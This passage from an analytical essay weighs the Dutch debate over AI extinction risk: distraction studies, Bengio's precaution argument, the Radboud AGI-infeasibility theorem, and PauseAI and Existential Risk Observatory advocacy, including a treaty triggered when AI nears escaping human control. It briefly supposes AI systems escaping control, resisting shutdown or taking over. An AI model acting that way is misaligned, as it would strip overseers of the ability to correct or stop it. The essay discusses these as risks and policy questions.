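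They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that there may be some distraction. Their evidence about politicians is fairly thin and mostly concerns one governor and one presidential order. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals. In three online experiments in 2024, they divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into groups. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks.

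The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effects on concern about immediate harms were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms, after headlines about extinction | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (1 to 5) | +0.18 |
| Their impact, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42 |
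| Their impact, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11, indistinguishable from zero |

The fall in the second experiment matches the distraction argument's prediction. But it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. In every experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

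This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants can rate both risks highly, while a ministry with one AI budget or a talk show with ten minutes has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

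The *Vrij Nederland* letter's complaint about airtime is of this institutional kind, so Hoes and Gilardi haven't refuted it. Researchers could test it by measuring how Dutch news programmes divided their time before and after extinction became a popular subject.

Messages about extinction may also be too ineffective to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that these messages haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. This counts against the distraction argument, but also against leading campaigns with extinction.

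The two concerns can even support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts will find it harder to respond to a pandemic or to an AI system that has escaped control.

### Bengio's reply to sceptics, and the best answer to it

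Bengio's general reply is that the sceptics bear the burden of proof. Nobody knows how to ensure that a system more intelligent than people does what its makers intend. Because the possible loss is so large, he thinks that people need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about, and that the sceptics' arguments fall far short of that.

Some critics compare concern about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. Bengio answers that the concern doesn't depend on infinite losses and that the chance isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5 percent.

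The best response comes from Müller and Spielkamp in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They object that the 5 percent figure summarises personal judgements. The probability of a coin landing heads can be estimated from many tosses, but there is no comparable record of civilisations building AGI. Putting such a number into a formula makes a guess look like a measurement. They add that once people multiply it by trillions of future lives, no present concern can outweigh the result, and a person's human rights count for almost nothing.

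Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reach a similar view after reviewing 81 academic papers on the subject. They say the scenarios can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They would rather examine who controls AI and how society uses it.

Müller and Spielkamp are right that the 5 percent estimate rests on weak evidence, and most AI researchers have no record of forecasting disasters. But a lack of good data doesn't make the probability zero, and the sceptics have no better data. The weak evidence matters most when a decision depends on the exact number. For a modest measure, such as having outsiders test powerful systems before release, the decision is the same at 5 percent as at 0.5 percent.

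Their objection to counting trillions of future lives doesn't weaken Bengio's case either. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 percent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Müller and Spielkamp could still say that rights shouldn't be traded against expected deaths. That is a good reason not to let extinction risk override every other concern, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

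### Where the camps agree

Both camps deny that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues think building it is infeasible. Guerzhoy rejects their proof but agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Bengio thinks progress could continue or could stall for decades, and that people can still influence what happens. PauseAI's campaign depends on people being able to stop AGI.

They mean different things by it, however. The Radboud group means that companies would fail if they tried to build AGI, while campaigners against extinction risk mean that governments could prevent them from trying. Someone who holds the Radboud view sees no need for a ban on AGI but also has little reason to oppose one, because they believe AGI won't be built anyway.

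Both camps also distrust what AI companies say about themselves. Radboud University's account of the paper by Guest and colleagues describes the inevitability of AI as a "marketing frame". Guest and colleagues compare AI companies with fossil-fuel producers. Bengio does too, and he also compares them with the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He expects a company to neglect dangers when the harm falls on everyone else, and he wants people who worry about present harms to join those who worry about extinction in demanding regulation.

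The Radboud group mostly suspects companies of exaggerating what their systems can do, while Bengio mostly suspects them of playing down the risks. Both suspicions may be justified, since companies have reason to impress customers and to reassure regulators.

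## How have Dutch risk advocates answered the critics?

Dutch campaigners have replied to people who object to talk of extinction, but apparently not to the Radboud group. Otto Barten, his Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI do not seem to have published a reply to either the Ingenia theorem or the 2025 letter to universities. Guerzhoy replied to the theorem, but he works in Canada and wrote about complexity theory rather than extinction. The clearest Dutch exchange, in November 2023, was about whether extinction is worth worrying about, and it took place ten months before the theorem appeared in a journal.

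### Dobbe and Meindertsma in *De Groene Amsterdammer*

Van Heezik (2023) interviewed both sides for *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (roughly, "Superintelligence on the loose"), an article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*. The critic Roel Dobbe is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology. The risk advocate Joep Meindertsma ran an IT company before he became a full-time activist and started PauseAI.

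Dobbe said that stories about extinction divert attention from existing risks, and that technology companies find them useful for avoiding regulation. Meindertsma saw no such conflict, because people who worry about extinction also pay a lot of attention to other dangers. Both could be right, since Dobbe was partly talking about money, including the millions that go to think tanks and the scholarships that draw students into the field. A student who accepts a scholarship may care about biased algorithms and still spend four years working on something else.

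Dobbe also objected that there is no scientific evidence for the high estimates of extinction risk that some AI developers give. Meindertsma asked how much that matters when the danger is so serious. He thinks the scenarios only need to be conceivable to justify research and precaution.

Meindertsma is right that nobody should wait for proof of a catastrophe, since the proof might be the catastrophe. But "conceivable" is a very low standard. Halting AI development could also conceivably delay a vaccine in the next pandemic, which would be a precautionary reason not to halt it. The standard is good enough for measures with few downsides, such as research. PauseAI's main demand, an international halt to training the most powerful models, would have far greater downsides, so justifying it requires plausible scenarios.

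PauseAI's *FAQ* tries to make the risk more concrete by asking whether readers would board a test flight if the engineers gave the plane a 14 percent chance of crashing, which is the average risk estimate it reports for AI researchers. The comparison makes the researchers' estimate look better grounded than it is, because aircraft engineers can test an engine and study earlier crashes. Still, few passengers would board a plane if its engineers said they had no idea how likely it was to crash.

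Dobbe spoke about the importance of scientific and well-founded scenarios, according to TU Delft's *Roel Dobbe in De Groene Amsterdammer on the security risks* (2023), so he doesn't reject scenario thinking altogether. The later review by Bareis and colleagues, which covers 81 papers, supports his complaint about the present state of the field. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary of that review, describes a fragmented literature with bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points.

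The Observatory said in its announcement of *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!*, an event on 30 May 2026, that it was compiling the most comprehensive overview yet of how AI might cause extinction, together with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. The scenarios range from a sudden takeover to "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their influence as AI systems take over more of the economy and government. The overview won't show how likely each scenario is, but it would at least let a critic like Dobbe point to the step he finds unbelievable.

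### Is there a safe hammer?

Many people who fear extinction hope to prevent it through alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with human values. Drawing on engineering, Dobbe doubts that anyone can build safety into a system. He said there is no safe atom bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use a thing and in what setting. In his view, the extinction movement disregards what system safety researchers already know about this.

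For example, a program that calculates drug doses may work well in one hospital and kill patients in another, where nurses enter weights in pounds instead of kilograms. Nobody would find that danger by inspecting the program alone.

The article contains no reply from Meindertsma on this point. He could have said that people fear AI, unlike a hammer, might resist being put away. That difference is real, but the setting still matters, because a system that resisted could do much less if people had never connected it to a network or given it a bank account.

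The example of the bomb suits PauseAI, since governments have tried to limit the danger of nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections, and PauseAI wants a treaty too. Dobbe would probably object more to its condition for lifting the ban, which is that people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. If safety depends on the setting, a proof about the system alone can't establish it.

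Dobbe and Meindertsma came closest to agreeing about OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he returned within days after pressure from Microsoft and a protest letter from employees. Dobbe had little sympathy for the safety views of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, but thought that Sutskever and some board members had wanted to commercialise less hastily. Meindertsma said the affair showed that people who want to make money were struggling with scientists who worry about the risks, which he thought disproved the idea of a conspiracy in the industry.

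In its FAQ, PauseAI responds to the suspicion that companies promote the subject of extinction for their own benefit. It says researchers and activists had been warning about the risk since the early 2000s, when they had no AI products to sell. According to PauseAI, OpenAI first mentioned the risk on 22 May 2023, more than two weeks after PauseAI had announced a protest outside the company, though it acknowledges that Altman had written about the risk on his own blog in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI.

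This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the worry. But Dobbe claimed that they use it, and a company can benefit from an idea it didn't invent. PauseAI adds that businesses normally play down the dangers of their products. That is true when customers might soon sue over those dangers, but a company may risk much less by discussing a disaster in the distant future.

### The petition that moved extinction to the background

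Meindertsma had already made a concession to people like Dobbe. In June 2023 a petition called *Politiek, neem controle over AI* ("Politicians, take control of AI") asked the Dutch parliament to act. Security Management's *Petitie Nederland moet voortouw nemen in EU bij regulering AI* names Kees Verhoeven, a former MP, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist, as the petition's founders. Van Heezik also counts Meindertsma among the initiators.

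Meindertsma told van Heezik that he had written an earlier version that gave existential risk more space. Fewer people would have signed that version, so the organisers shifted the emphasis to existing risks such as prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. According to Dommering (2023), an emeritus professor of information law, nearly 600 well-known Dutch people had signed the revised petition when the organisers presented it to parliament on 13 June.

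The organisers argued that politicians had been too passive in the early years of the internet and shouldn't repeat the mistake. They asked for three things that even someone who dismissed extinction risk could have supported: rules before the end of the year, more scientific knowledge about AI, and an assessment by every ministry of where AI would have a fundamental influence.

Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, two Dutch organisations that work on technology and civil rights, still refused to sign. Van Heezik says this is because such organisations are "allergic" to existential risk, but he quotes neither, so this is his interpretation. It is plausible, because their stated priorities were close to the petition's. Bits of Freedom had told parliament that European AI law should protect fundamental rights. In August 2023 both groups signed a letter asking the political parties for a minister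 of digital affairs with a say in every cabinet decision with a digital side (Amnesty, Bits of Freedom, Open State Foundation, SETUP and Waag, 2023).

Waag (2022) had also told parliament that the term "artificial intelligence" conceals something, because it makes decisions seem beyond challenge. The Radboud group makes a similar complaint. An organisation that sees AI mainly as a way for officials to hide behind a computer has an obvious reason to dislike talk of machines with aims of their own, because such talk lets officials shift the blame to the machine.

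The Netherlands had a painful recent example in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In a September 2023 speech, Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs, described meeting some of the victims. She said an AI risk model had picked these parents out for checks, and many then had to repay thousands of euros they didn't owe (van Huffelen, 2023). This "ordinary" AI, as she called it, ruined people's lives without being superintelligent, which helps explain why a Dutch civil rights group might put such cases first.

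### What the compromise achieved

Van Huffelen answered the petition on 7 July 2023 in a letter to parliament that dealt mostly with the government's own algorithms (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2023). She acknowledged the organisers' concerns, but did not mention extinction, and said that politicians were already taking control through the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty.

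The petitioners wanted people to know whenever AI had produced a message or was talking to them. Van Huffelen made a narrower promise, to investigate how officials could always state in their decisions whether they had used an algorithm or risk profile. In response to the request for research into AI's risks, she pointed to a programme with 51 partners and a budget of 87 million euros. She called this work "AI-safety", but described it as research on trustworthy and explainable AI in particular.

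That may be valuable research. A family that knows why an algorithm flagged it for fraud can contest the decision. But the research is only loosely related to controlling a system that is better than people at planning and hacking. Meindertsma's compromise gained signatures, and the government could then respond without considering the risk that had originally worried him.

The term "AI safety" caused the same ambiguity in parliament. According to *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement of a debate in Amsterdam, the MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz filed a motion for more scientific research on AI safety, which passed unanimously. Critics and campaigners could both welcome the motion because each could take the term to mean a different kind of research.

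In a later policy note, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, the MP Dassen complains of an "alarming lack of urgency" about AI in parliament. He says AI is arriving like a tsunami but politicians treat it as just another promising innovation, and that concrete proposals are largely missing.

Some institutions took a position between the two camps that doesn't depend on whether AGI is feasible. In March 2023, TNO, a large Dutch research organisation, responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause with *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023). TNO agreed that urgent action was needed, because companies had invested 223 billion dollars in AI that still didn't do "what we want", but it preferred a European approach. Outside the Netherlands, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks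 are serious, but objects when AGI and superintelligence get so much attention that people neglect the models already in use.

### Barten's answer to a different sceptic

The Radboud claim reached the Dutch technology press on 30 September 2024, when Computable ran the headline that AI would never be smarter than people (*Radboud Universiteit AI wordt nooit slimmer dan mens*, 2024). On 15 November, Barten published *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* in TIME. There he responded to Yann LeCun rather than to the Radboud claim. LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, had compared worrying about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920".

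Barten replied that technology can advance in sudden leaps. The transformer, a neural network design from 2017, made today's language models possible. He wrote that after another such breakthrough, a few months of training might be enough to reach AGI, so the rules have to be ready beforehand.

This is a reasonable answer to LeCun, whose comparison is about timing. It would not work against the Ingenia theorem if the theorem applied to human behaviour, because the theorem also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, such as a new transformer. Barten would first need Guerzhoy's objection that the proof doesn't deal with human behaviour in particular.

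His article also contains the kind of claim the Radboud group attacks. In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, a copy posted on an online forum, he says that the industry's efforts will likely lead to AGI, which he defines as machines with "human-like cognition". He doesn't need such a strong definition, because the danger doesn't depend on the machines being human-like.

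A Radboud sceptic could accept his proposed treaty more easily than his forecast. The treaty's members, which should include at least the United States and China, would have to act only once AI came too close to escaping human control. If van Rooij and colleagues are right and no system ever gets near that point, the members would only have to pay for some monitoring.

But Barten's argument about leapfrogging is a problem for his own treaty. If one training run could go from harmless to dangerous within months, governments might get very little warning. They would have to test systems during training as well as afterwards, and agree in advance which results should stop a training run.

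The Observatory's funding is relevant to how far people should trust it. Van Heezik reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, sponsors it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio* introduces Tallinn, one of the panellists, as an investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. By the standards of the 2025 letter, that is a conflict of interest, but it's hard to say in which direction it would bias the Observatory. Fear of AI might help a company with a reputation for safety, while a treaty that halted training would hurt it.

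Van Heezik also wrongly says Barten was a student when he started the organisation, a claim that fits the article's account of billionaires luring students into the field. According to the podcast London Futurists, Barten had already worked as an energy engineer, data scientist and entrepreneur.

The Observatory hasn't always sought out its opponents. *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk* describes an Amsterdam event it held with two Dutch MPs in the audience. All the experts it mentioned had "good AI existential risk expertise", and the Observatory thought the moderator's knowledge of the subject was important to the debate's success. This is normal for a campaign to inform politicians, but an event with Dobbe or van Rooij on stage would have tested the argument better.

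### Does PauseAI believe AGI is inevitable?

The closest PauseAI comes to answering the Radboud group is a general page, *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, which summarises an article by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy. PauseAI answers the objection that AI cannot have human-like capabilities by saying that AI already shows some, such as creativity and skill at many games, and that there is "no fundamental reason" why it could not keep improving in every dimension of intelligence.

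The Ingenia theorem is meant to supply such a reason, so PauseAI's reply assumes what the Radboud group disputes. Van Rooij and colleagues would also reject the examples, since they would call a creative chatbot a decoy. PauseAI makes a better argument in its next sentence, that AI doesn't need consciousness or emotions to be dangerous.

The page also says that continued progress makes powerful AI "inevitable at some point". This is very close to the industry claim that the Radboud group set out to refute. It also seems to conflict with PauseAI's FAQ, which says that AGI is not inevitable because it takes many expensive engineers and an unrestricted supply of very complex hardware. The two statements are compatible if PauseAI means that AGI will come unless people stop it. But PauseAI would still need an argument that continued progress would lead to AGI, and the theorem's critics have only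 shown that nobody has proved it wouldn't.

### What do the Radboud authors say about extinction?

Dutch risk advocates have said little directly about the criticism, of which the main example is the September 2026 letter to *Vrij Nederland*. The signatories demand to know where the 10 percent figure comes from. This is essentially the objection Dobbe raised in 2023, and Meindertsma's reply about precaution would apply to it as well.

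The letter leaves out the theorem, even though, if van Rooij's argument is right, the shortest answer to a television guest who fears superintelligence is that nobody can build it by machine learning. Perhaps not all the other signatories accept the proof, or they thought a magazine's readers would not want to hear about complexity theory. Without the theorem, people can agree with the letter even if they think Guerzhoy is right. The signatories also accept that AI may be able to write powerful code, and code is what Meindertsma feared most.

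### Meindertsma's forecasts, three years on

In November 2023 PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, thought that an AI that could end humanity might exist within a year. No publicly known AI came close to having that ability. When the year ended, even the best models failed nearly every problem in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that newer models have since largely solved. PauseAI's FAQ was more cautious, stating that existing models were not an existential threat, that most of the next ones probably wouldn't be either, and that superintelligence might take months or decades.

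However, he only said that such an AI *might* exist. The outcome is embarrassing if he thought the chance was 60 percent, but not if he thought it was 5 percent. Nobody can score the forecast properly without a number, which is a good reason for campaigners to give one, however rough.

His other forecast was less extreme. He told van Heezik that he worried most about malicious people using AI to hack all kinds of systems, possibly quite soon. The AI would only need to be better than a good hacker at finding security flaws, not superintelligent. Anyone could then write a virus that disabled or infected most of the world's devices, which would be terrible for food supplies and everything else that depends on the internet.

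Criminals now use AI for hacking, but the worldwide virus in Meindertsma's scenario has not appeared. The scenario left out the defenders, who can use the same AI to find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. That helps a bank with a security team more than a village clinic that hasn't updated its computers for three years.

Dobbe contrasted existing risks with potential future ones. AI-enabled hacking blurs that distinction. In 2023 it was mostly a potential risk, and the man warning about it also feared extinction, but people can work on preventing such hacking without believing in superintelligence.
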